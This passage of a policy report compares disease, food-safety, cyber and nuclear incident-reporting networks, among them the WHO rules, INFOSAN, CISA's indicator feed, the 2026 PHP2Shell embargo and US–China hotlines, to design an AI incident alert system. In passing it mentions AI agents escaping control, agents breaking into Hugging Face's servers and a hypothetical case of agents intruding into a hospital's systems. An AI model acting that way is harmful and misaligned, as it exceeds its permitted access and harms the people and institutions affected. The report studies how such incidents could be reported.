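A government that expects ProMED to report an outbreak next week gains only a week by hiding it, and then has to explain its silence. Unofficial reports raise the chance of exposure in the earlier formula for when a government benefits from silence, even though their publishers can't force governments to disclose anything. WHO's right to ask for confirmation makes these reports more effective, because the government then has to confirm or deny them.

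Asking governments about credible rumours would be one of the easier features of the health system to copy for AI, because the secretariat of a voluntary network could do it even if members had no duty to answer. It would work best for incidents with visible victims, as outbreaks have, and would do little to uncover the theft of model weights.

### What reporting cost South Africa

In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a new variant of the COVID-19 virus. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. The European Union and the United States followed within days, although WHO had advised against such bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill at detecting variants.

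The variant, which WHO named Omicron, was already in other countries. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. Britain lifted its travel restrictions in mid-December, when Omicron was spreading quickly there. The bans had therefore mainly hurt the countries that searched hardest for new variants, and a health minister elsewhere could reasonably have concluded that it was safer to search less.

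The regulations allow countries to go beyond WHO's recommendations, but they must give their scientific reasons if their measures seriously disrupt travel or trade. Worsnop (2019), in *Provoking Barriers*, found that close to a quarter of states imposed travel or trade barriers against WHO's advice during both the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013-2016 ebola outbreak* puts the figure for Ebola at 58 of 187 states. Of these, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a badly affected country, and 15 imposed lesser restrictions, such as quarantine or requiring a medical certificate.

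COVID-19 led to far more barriers. When WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, it said there was no reason for measures that unnecessarily interfered with travel or trade. The United States announced a ban on travellers from China the next day, and about 150 countries had restricted travel by the end of March, according to Chatham House's *Does Restricting Travel During a Pandemic Work?* (2020). Some of those restrictions may have been sensible, but even sensible restrictions give the next country that finds an outbreak less reason to report it.

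These costs can be large. The briefing note *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions* reports that Mexico lost nearly a million visits and about $2.8 billion in tourism during the 2009 flu pandemic.

Worsnop also argues that WHO may make matters worse by declaring an emergency, because a declaration draws attention to the outbreak and WHO cannot penalize governments that ignore its advice. An AI network with a top alert level could have the same problem. Governments might respond to an "escalate" message by banning the developer's products, whether or not a ban would contain the incident. The developer's own government would then have a reason to argue for a milder label.

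### Did governments respond to rewards?

A change in African governments' incentives to report meningitis comes close to an experiment on this question. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so a government that reported cases could make the journey harder for its own citizens. After a large epidemic in 1996, an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that their cases had passed a threshold, so governments had to report cases to get it.

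*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) used reports from 54 African countries to test the main idea of the economic model of outbreak reporting described earlier. Two of the three researchers had built that model. Under the Saudi rules, about 5 per cent of countries stopped reporting meningitis each year, beyond the earlier trend. Once vaccine supplies depended on reporting, the trend reversed and about 6 per cent began reporting each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar changes.

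The countries whose reporting dropped were mostly outside the "meningitis belt", the part of Africa where epidemics are frequent. They could plausibly claim to have no cases, whereas nobody would have believed that claim from a country with a long history of large epidemics. Reporting also recovered most strongly after 1996 in the countries outside the belt.

The evidence that rewards increase reporting is stronger than the evidence that fear reduces it. When the researchers measured meningitis reports relative to measles reports, the decline under the Saudi rules became smaller and only weakly significant, while the later rise remained. WHO also introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis around the same time as the vaccine scheme, which may explain part of the rise. But the new method should have increased reporting most inside the meningitis belt, and the larger change was outside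 it.

The vaccine worked as a reward because countries needed it and could get it cheaply only by reporting. An AI network would need a comparable reward, such as the fast help with foreign servers suggested earlier. General security advice would not work, since a country could get it without reporting an incident.

### INFOSAN, where nobody has to report

INFOSAN, the international network of food safety authorities, is entirely voluntary, although a serious enough food-borne outbreak may also fall under the health regulations. The network had more than 600 members from 190 countries by 2020, according to Food Safety News' *INFOSAN members discuss network's role in food safety* (2020). Almost every government has joined, just as almost every government accepts the health regulations. Governments seem willing to join without a legal duty when joining requires little more than a letter naming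 a contact point.

Use is far more uneven. In *The FAO/WHO International Food Safety Authorities Network in Review, 2004–2018*, Savelli, Bradshaw and colleagues found that nine countries were each involved in 24 or more food safety events between 2011 and 2017. These figures overstate the participation of less active members, because the researchers counted a country as involved if the secretariat contacted it about food it had imported, so a country could appear in the data without ever having sent a warning.

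In 2013, 39 of 53 European countries took part in at least one event, but none of the 47 African countries did. By 2017 the African figure had risen to 40. The increase may partly reflect real progress and partly a few large incidents that reached many importers. One event in the period involved 73 countries, compared with an average of four.

The secretariat has less freedom than WHO has under the health regulations. It passes on details of an event only after a national authority has validated them, which keeps out false rumours but also means that an authority can delay a true report by not responding. When the secretariat asks a contact point for information, it expects an acknowledgement within 24 hours. Savelli and colleagues analysed 459 such requests and concluded that members had become more responsive but obstacles to fast sharing remained.

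To identify those obstacles, Savelli surveyed the network's members worldwide, interviewed a small group of them and studied how they used its website (*A mixed-method exploration into the experiences of members*, 2021). Savelli, who worked for WHO at the time, recommends outreach to keep individual officials interested, training to improve their technical skills, and lobbying to win political support. This suggests that many quiet members lack the motivation, ability or permission to take part, rather than deliberately exploiting the others. In the interviews, members' willingness to accept information depended on its authenticity and the supplier's reputation, so a new AI network has reason to check its first alerts with particular care.

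INFOSAN also gets much of its information from systems that others built. PulseNet International, a network of laboratories that compare the genetic fingerprints of bacteria, has often been the first to tell the secretariat that outbreaks in different countries are connected. European Union law requires members to report serious food risks to the EU's rapid alert system. Its staff tell INFOSAN every day about the risks that affect countries outside Europe, and INFOSAN then follows up with the importers. A voluntary AI network could likewise draw on the incident reports that some jurisdictions already require from developers, provided that their laws allowed regulators to pass the reports on.

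## Do cyber defenders share what they know, or wait for others to?

In the best-documented cyber security network, most members received warnings but sent none. Many such networks carry warnings that reveal little about the sender. A company that finds a hacker in its systems can send others the internet address the attack came from without saying whether the attack succeeded. This takes some staff time and may help a competitor, but it seldom drives away customers. A health ministry, by contrast, can't report cholera without admitting that its country has cholera. Cyber security networks are therefore a good place to see how much members share when they have little to hide.

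### Teams, industries and machines

The oldest networks link incident-response teams. FIRST, their worldwide association, was founded in 1990, two years after a self-copying program disrupted much of the early internet and the people trying to stop it struggled to reach one another. It has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries. Existing members vouch for new ones, and a team that joins mainly gains contacts abroad who will probably answer its calls. Politics limits who those contacts can be. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls, and suspended all Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. The 2022 suspensions left teams that traced an attack to Russia with no fellow member there to contact.

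The European Union's national teams belong to the CSIRTs Network, which was set up by law. Companies in important sectors must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours of learning of it, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. National authorities must then inform any other member states the incident affects. The duty to report therefore starts with the company, and the health regulations are weakest at this first step.

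Each information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) serves a single industry. The US government began encouraging them in 1998, and banks founded theirs a year later. A bank can report an attack to the centre's staff, who remove the bank's name before warning its competitors. Members usually pay a fee, but the centre for US state and local governments long relied on federal money and began charging only when that ended in September 2025.

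Machine-to-machine feeds work without a person reading them. A feed is a constantly updated list of indicators, such as the addresses attackers use or the digital fingerprints of their files. The recipient's software can block anything on the list within seconds. These feeds are the cyber equivalent of Interpol's passport database.

### How far may a message travel?

A sender may trust the recipient of a warning but not everyone the recipient might forward it to. The Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains, lets the sender mark each message with a colour that shows how widely it may be shared. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

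| Label | Who may see the message | A possible AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | The name of an employee suspected of stealing model weights |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A weakness that a developer has not yet repaired |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need the information to protect themselves | Accounts that an escaped agent has used |
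| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | A common fault in the way developers seal their tests |
| Clear | Anyone | Advice to users to replace their access keys |

The labels have no legal force of their own. If a recipient forwards an amber message to a journalist, the sender usually responds by leaving that recipient out next time. This works reasonably well among people who expect to need each other again.

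A cautious label can also make a warning useless. An official who receives a red-label warning about an intruder in a hospital supplier's network is not allowed to tell the hospital or the supplier without the sender's permission. An AI network that used the protocol would need senders who could answer requests for permission at any hour.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing feed is the best test of free-riding, because auditors have examined it every two years. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set it up in 2016. It is free and voluntary, and federal agencies, companies, industry centres, local governments and foreign partners can use it to send and receive indicators.

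Most members only received what others shared. Nextgov, a US news site on government technology, reported in June 2018 that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing. More than 150 had joined by then. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed the programme's early years and recommended that CISA get more members to share, finish upgrading the system and hire staff for training and outreach (DHS OIG, 2020).

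The programme then grew quickly and shrank even faster. The figures below, from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), combine indicators and defensive measures (ways of blocking a threat).

| Year | Federal members | Other members | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
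| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The volume of information shared had little to do with the number of members. In 2021 the programme lost half its members, and volume fell by less than a fifth. In 2022 it lost another tenth of them, and volume fell by 92 per cent. The 2022 drop came after one federal agency, which had been supplying about 9 million items, stopped sharing. The inspector general, quoted in The Washington Times (2024), said the agency had "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system into the shared one.

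The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single contributor. A cyber security platform joined that March and added more than 4 million items to each of the programme's two main collections. Its items made up 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one. The platform passes on data from its own customers, so these items may come from many organisations, but the programme could lose all of those sources if the platform decided to stop sharing.

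Automated Indicator Sharing resembles the lopsided network in the earlier arithmetic, where one member has most of the incidents, except that its big contributors did share for a time. They did so although they got back much less than they gave. A government agency may share because its job is to protect others, and a security company may gain customers by sharing. An AI network might similarly persuade one large developer to supply most of its alerts, but it could then lose them overnight if that developer stopped sharing.

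Many others sent nothing, and federal agencies had their own reasons. According to Mondaq's summary of an earlier inspectors' report, some feared jeopardising ongoing operations, and many could not move information from classified systems to unclassified ones. Some wanted to share only within government, or only with the industry they were responsible for, but the programme offered one feed for everybody. That last obstacle is easy to avoid, as Interpol's diffusions already do by letting the sender choose the recipients.

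For private members, the reasons seem to have been more ordinary. DHS OIG found that CISA had not done enough to recruit and keep them. It also found that membership rose in 2019 and 2020 but that CISA made limited progress on the quality of the information (DHS OIG, 2022). According to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024), the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". For example, a member who receives an address with no explanation has to guess whether to block it. Members who get little from a feed have little reason to contribute to it, and the feed then gets worse.

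Auditors asked 135 members for their views on the programme, and only 10 replied, none of them federal. The private members they interviewed in 2025 said they found it useful, but people who had stopped looking at the feed were probably less likely to reply.

Running the feed costs about $1 million a month. At that rate, each item shared in 2024 cost a little over $1, while each item in 2023 would have cost about $11. These figures don't measure whether any item stopped an attack. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that CISA spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 but had no detailed breakdown of the spending.

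### The law that protects companies that share

Congress had tried to remove legal risk as an obstacle to sharing before the programme began. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, nobody can sue a company for passing on an indicator if the company follows the Act's rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, and the Act limits how regulators can use what a company shares to punish it. The Act does not require anyone to share, and it does not protect companies from lawsuits over the break-in itself, such as those brought by hospital patients whose records were stolen.

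The protection was temporary and expired on 30 September 2025, as the federal government was about to shut down. Congress restored it retroactively on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days before Congress extended it to 30 September 2026. Companies had to plan around three expiry dates within a year. During a lapse, a company's lawyer could not have known that Congress would later restore the protection retroactively, so the safe advice was to wait before sharing.

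CISA officials told the auditors they expected fewer indicators if the Act expired. They said they had no immediate plans to close the feed but would review whether it was worth its cost.

The Act's effect on this programme is hard to judge, because the same legal protection applied from 2016 to 2024 while membership nearly tripled and then fell by two thirds. Liability may matter more for the detailed reports that companies exchange through industry centres, because those reports can reveal more about the sender. A similar law for AI would not protect senders from lawsuits over damage done by their own products.

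### Do the feeds contain anything new?

Two studies compared feeds directly. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) collected 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of malicious files, some free and some commercial. They measured how much each feed contained, how many of its entries appeared in no other feed, how quickly entries appeared, and how much of a known threat the feed covered.

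Most addresses appeared in only one feed. Even similar feeds often had only about a tenth of their entries in common. The researchers tested coverage against a large block of unused internet addresses, where almost any visitor is a computer probing for weaknesses. Most feeds listed fewer than 2 per cent of these visitors, and larger feeds were not reliably better.

Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A Different Cup of TI?*, compared two leading commercial suppliers of threat intelligence, whose services are too expensive for many organisations. Both suppliers said they tracked the same 22 groups of attackers, but their indicators for those groups overlapped by only 2.5 to 4 per cent on average. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, it reached one about a month later than the other on average.

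A small overlap means each member has something useful to share, but it also suggests that the members together are missing a great deal. Suppose two suppliers each list 1,000 of a threat group's indicators, and 30 appear on both lists. The second supplier has found 3 per cent of the first one's list, so if both searched at random, it has probably found about 3 per cent of all the group's indicators. The group would then have about 33,000 indicators, and the two lists combined would cover about 6 per cent of them. Their true coverage could be much higher, because real suppliers watch different customers in different countries rather than searching at random.

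The month's delay is the more worrying result for an alert network, because attackers can change addresses in a day. A late indicator won't keep an intruder out, but it can still help a company discover that someone broke in last month.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds. Wasted time bothered them more than poor coverage. They wanted warnings that were relevant to their organisation and quick for an analyst to deal with. A contact point for AI incidents would also have a small staff, so it might find ten explained alerts a month more useful than a million addresses.

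### Making members contribute

Unlike Automated Indicator Sharing, the Cyber Threat Alliance requires every member to contribute. The security companies Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec started it in 2014, and it now has a few dozen members. Its software scores what each company submits, with more credit for context such as who is behind an attack, and a company must reach a minimum score to keep its access.

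Members also warn one another before they publish research. In May 2018 Cisco gave the other members advance notice of VPNFilter, malicious software that had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices. These members could then update their products before the public announcement alerted the attackers.

The rule seems to keep out companies that want to receive information without sharing any. It is harder to tell whether it produces better warnings, since outsiders can't compare the alliance with a version of itself that had no rule. Its members were also unusually easy to persuade, because security companies find new indicators every day and losing access for even a week would hurt them. A minimum score can also encourage members to send whatever earns points.

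A hospital could not meet such a requirement. If Automated Indicator Sharing had imposed one in 2018, it might have kept only half a dozen members outside the federal government, and the organisations least able to protect themselves would have lost the feed. Free-riding is a problem when a company with a large security team does it, but letting a hospital receive warnings without contributing any is close to the purpose of a public warning system.

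AI networks could therefore require leading developers, who have proposed an exchange of their own, to contribute information, and give everyone else free alerts. There is demand for some arrangement of this kind. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders what would do most for AI security. Sharing information and incidents came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, but only sixth in cost-effectiveness.

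### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, cyber defenders faced the danger that a warning would reach attackers before its recipients could act on it. The usual complaint about cyber networks is the opposite, that they share too little.

PHP is a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. A developer noticed the first signs of a serious flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the volunteers and staff responsible considered several repairs, each with drawbacks, and could not reach the consensus their rules required. Work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls this a structural failure.

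On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, working on an OpenAI programme, showed that attackers could use the flaw to take control of a web server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The repair became urgent, and the people involved had to prepare it in secret.

Secrecy was difficult because PHP's developers publish source code, which other organisations turn into the software that people install. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes the precautions. These distributors received the fix early so they could all release it at the same time. OpenAI and the security company Wiz contacted large hosting companies. Firewall suppliers such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect sites that would be slow to update, and the team helped fix old versions PHP no longer supported.

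Nearly 100 suppliers were working under the same embargo, according to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). With that many participants, a leak is likely even if each is careful. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak was about 63 per cent. With 20 participants it would have been 18 per cent, but most websites would then have had no fix ready.

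The secret lasted almost ten weeks. On 16 October a researcher told Chainguard, a company that distributes software, only that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the problem that same night with its own tools and an AI model. On 20 October the reference numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online, and people started looking for them. PHP's developers moved the release forward from 22 to 21 October. Calif then accidentally published a video of the attack. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that copies spread after Calif deleted the original.

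Chainguard released its repaired software on the morning of 21 October, more than six hours before everyone else. Attackers could then study the repair to work out the flaw. Lorenc says other companies had already confirmed attacks, which would have justified an early release. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replies that those companies had seen only failed attempts. The two also disagree about whether Chainguard told the group first. Barnes, who runs a PHP news site, sides with the foundation, arguing that someone is always probing for weaknesses, so failed attempts can't justify ending an embargo.

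A Traffic Light label would not have settled this, because Chainguard forwarded no confidential message. It gave away the secret by protecting its users. The others could leave Chainguard off the next early-notice list, but its customers would then be exposed on release day. Members of an AI network will face the same problem whenever one of them fixes a weakness that its competitors' models share.

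### What attacks followed

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. Somebody had either obtained the details or found them independently. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that large-scale activity began soon after the release. By 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials told Constantin that none had succeeded (*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, 2026).

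*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and had broken into a network connected to the US government. Two days later, the feared mass attacks had still not arrived. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) credits the embargo, which largely held, and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit.

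The precautions themselves were disruptive. Britain took more than 30 government services offline, and Japanese banks went offline too. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether defenders overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't show whether they did, because the shutdowns may be part of the reason there were so few.

Many recipients also had trouble acting on the warning. InfoQ reports that website operators spent release day trying to find out whether they used PHP, where to get the repair and how to check that it had worked. The first repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws four weeks later, one of them left over from October. Operators who had already updated had to update again.

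## Can rival governments keep a warning line working?

The people who repaired PHP quarreled over a leak, but they all wanted the websites that use PHP to stay up. The United States and China, which would have the most AI incidents to report, don't share an aim like that. Each suspects the other of spying, and an engineer's mistake in one country can look like an attack in the other.

Rival governments have built warning lines for cyber attacks, military accidents and nuclear leaks. When those lines failed, it was usually because a government chose not to use them, even though its officials knew whom to call.

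### Lists of whom to call

The UN's directory of cyber contacts is the simplest arrangement of this kind. UN members agreed on it by consensus in 2023, and it opened in May 2024. A government can name a diplomat, a technical expert or both for other governments to contact about a serious cyber incident. Joining is voluntary, and more than 110 of the UN's 193 members had done so by 2025.

UN staff are supposed to send every contact a test message, called a ping, every six months so that they can find dead addresses before an emergency. A reply shows only that somebody reads the mailbox, and that person may have no engineer to ask and no authority to discuss a real intrusion. An AI network could set a harder test, such as timing how long each contact takes to find out which company runs a particular server in its country.

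A rival may also fear that replying to a notice will look like an admission of fault. In 2021 a UN group of experts from 25 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that a government can acknowledge a notice without accepting the claims in it. An AI network could easily adopt the same rule.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has a similar list for its 57 members, which include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. Under voluntary measures they first adopted in 2013, each member names a contact, updates the details every year and reports any change within 30 days. Nearly all have named one. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled a satellite internet service that Ukraine's armed forces used, and Western governments blamed Russia. The contact list did not help, because Russia had no misunderstanding to clear up.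 Such lines are for governments that want to avoid a clash, so an AI line would be equally useless against a deliberate attack.

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime with about 80 member countries, goes further by requiring each member to keep a contact point open 24 hours a day, seven days a week, to help with investigations. If police in one country ask, another must quickly arrange for data on a server to be kept for at least 60 days, although it can refuse if it considers the offence political or the request a threat to its security.

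This is close to what a victim of stolen model weights would need, but preservation only keeps evidence from disappearing. It doesn't lock the thief out of the server, and obtaining the data usually requires a separate legal request that can take months. China and Russia haven't joined the convention. Both signed a newer UN cybercrime convention in 2025 that provides for its own 24-hour network, so police may eventually be able to ask Beijing for help with thefts by ordinary criminals.

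### Calls that nobody took

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. Both have worked badly, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in 1999, after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island.

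The defence link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its servers in under 13 hours.

On 4 February 2023 a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. The telephone line worked, but China refused to talk in order to show its anger, as it had in August 2022, when it cancelled several military dialogues because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

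In 1999, 2001 and 2023, the US government wanted to talk just when the Chinese government felt wronged. An AI accident could easily put them in the same position. If an American company's AI agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, US officials would call to explain, but Chinese leaders might see more advantage in protesting publicly than in taking the call.

The lines between Washington and Moscow have a better record, though the two countries were no friendlier. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an important letter from the Soviet leader took about 12 hours to arrive and be decoded. The two governments installed a direct teleprinter line the following year, and operators sent test messages over it every hour. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, President Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that US aircraft heading for the fighting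 were going to help a damaged American ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

Since 1988 the two countries have also run Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, offices that exchange notices about missile launches and other military activity. Most of these messages are routine, so staff on both sides have practice sending and reading them. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep announcing long-range missile launches. In November 2024 it used the centres to warn Washington shortly before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine, which the United States was arming.

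Russia had a selfish reason to send that warning, since American radar operators might otherwise have mistaken the launch for a nuclear attack. A government will probably use an AI warning line for the same reason, when silence could bring retaliation for something it did not intend. It has much less reason to report an incident that the other side would never notice.

### What Chernobyl changed

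A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Sweden's government was the first foreign government to find out, through radiation measurements in Sweden. On the morning of 28 April, staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl, found radioactive dust on a worker's shoes and at first suspected their own reactor. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening, some 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences.

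Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. More than 130 countries and organisations have joined. The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. The government of the country where the accident happens must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety and inspects nuclear sites.

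Two features of the convention would suit AI. A government has to give notice when a release is likely, before anyone is hurt, whereas the AI laws discussed earlier mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. The convention also lists what the message must contain, including the time and place, the assumed cause, how the situation may develop, the weather and the protective measures taken. A government that reported only "an incident at a power station" would clearly break the rules. China's early reports on COVID-19 might have been more useful if they had been required to cover such a list.

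Notification is optional for nuclear weapons. Governments with these weapons would probably not have joined otherwise, and they would surely want the same exemption for military AI.

The duty to report is binding but unenforced. In the autumn of 2017, dozens of laboratories detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature, in the air over Europe. When the IAEA asked its members about the source, none admitted to an accident. Scientists traced the cloud back and concluded that it most likely came from the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that its plant was responsible. The convention may not have applied, because the levels over Europe were too low to harm anyone. Even if it did apply, the IAEA could not use it to compel a country to admit to the release.

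Radioactive dust at least blows across borders where others can measure it, whereas a stolen model leaves no such trace.

### Lost and stolen nuclear material

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database is a closer match for model theft. Since 1995 governments have used it to tell one another about nuclear and other radioactive material that somebody has lost, stolen, found or tried to sell. About 145 countries take part voluntarily, and by the end of 2023 they had reported more than 4,200 incidents going back to 1993. The IAEA links about 350 of these to trafficking or malicious use, and most of the rest are incidents such as losses and thefts for scrap metal.

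The IAEA shares the details with members through their contact points but publishes only totals and trends, so a government can report a loss without making it public. Even so, only 31 countries, about a fifth of the members, reported anything for 2023, though some of the others will have had nothing to report.

The database's worst gap is in its records of the most dangerous material. Several times, including in Georgia and Moldova, police have caught smugglers with small amounts of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb. In most publicly known seizures of this kind, nobody had reported the material missing. Its owner may have concealed the loss or never noticed it. AI developers could also fail to notice a theft, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a stock-take would find nothing missing.

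### Sharing secrets through a third party

Governments often know about a danger but keep quiet to protect the way they found out. If the United States published a satellite photograph of a secret nuclear plant, the plant's owner would learn how good the satellite was and build the next plant underground. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), they argue that an international body can ease it by receiving the secret, checking it and acting on it without sharing it more widely.

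Carnegie and Carson's main evidence comes from the IAEA, which was not well equipped to handle other countries' intelligence until the early 1990s. After inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's nuclear programme they had missed, the agency improved its ability to receive and protect intelligence. Carnegie and Carson gathered data on disclosures to the agency and examined the known cases of countries seeking nuclear weapons. They found that governments shared more intelligence after the change, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

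They acknowledge that a body relying on secret tips depends on the countries with the best spies, which can choose what to share, and that outsiders cannot check its reasoning. China might well distrust an AI secretariat whose information came mostly from American intelligence agencies and American companies.

Carnegie and Carson's nuclear evidence is also about governments that reported someone else's wrongdoing. A secretariat that protects secrets well could persuade a government to share what its spies had learned about a criminal group with a stolen model. It would be less able to persuade a government to report its own company's failure, because that government fears the reaction of the other countries, which have to receive the alert.

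The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no such body in prospect. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, as insisting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China launched its own AI cooperation organisation in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The US and Chinese governments have instead been negotiating a direct line.

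### The proposed US–China channel

The idea took shape around President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Karson and Koh report that China's foreign ministry announced a US-China dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two governments would also discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, probably within four to eight weeks.

The first detailed proposal came four months later, when Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reports that Bessent suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, he presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty. The Americans kept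 export controls on AI chips out of the talks, though this is the issue China most wants to reopen. China's state news agency said only that the two sides had discussed AI, and Beijing did not say whether it accepted the proposal.

Trump's public position was harder to reconcile with the plan. On 24 September, before meeting President Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry confirmed the same day that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue. A day earlier, at the UN Security Council, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called for a global alert system, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had called for fast, shared incident reporting.

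Both governments announced the channel at the end of Xi's visit, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out their official texts. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and said another round of talks would take place by November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's text has the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI", although the White House had said that the leaders agreed to use the new name. Since the two governments published different names for the technology, they are unlikely to have agreed on what counts as an incident.

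Trump and Xi also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The history of older military lines suggests that this one, which is separate from the AI channel, will be the first to stop working in a dispute.

Bessent discussed the AI channel again in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the US and China had agreed to set up a direct way of alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, but warned against "illusions" about their differences.

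Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed on minimum safeguards for AI, just after Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China. The most concrete result Bessent described to CNBC was that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he called for American companies to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work.

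By early December 2026, neither government had announced that the incident channel was open. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the two governments have not settled

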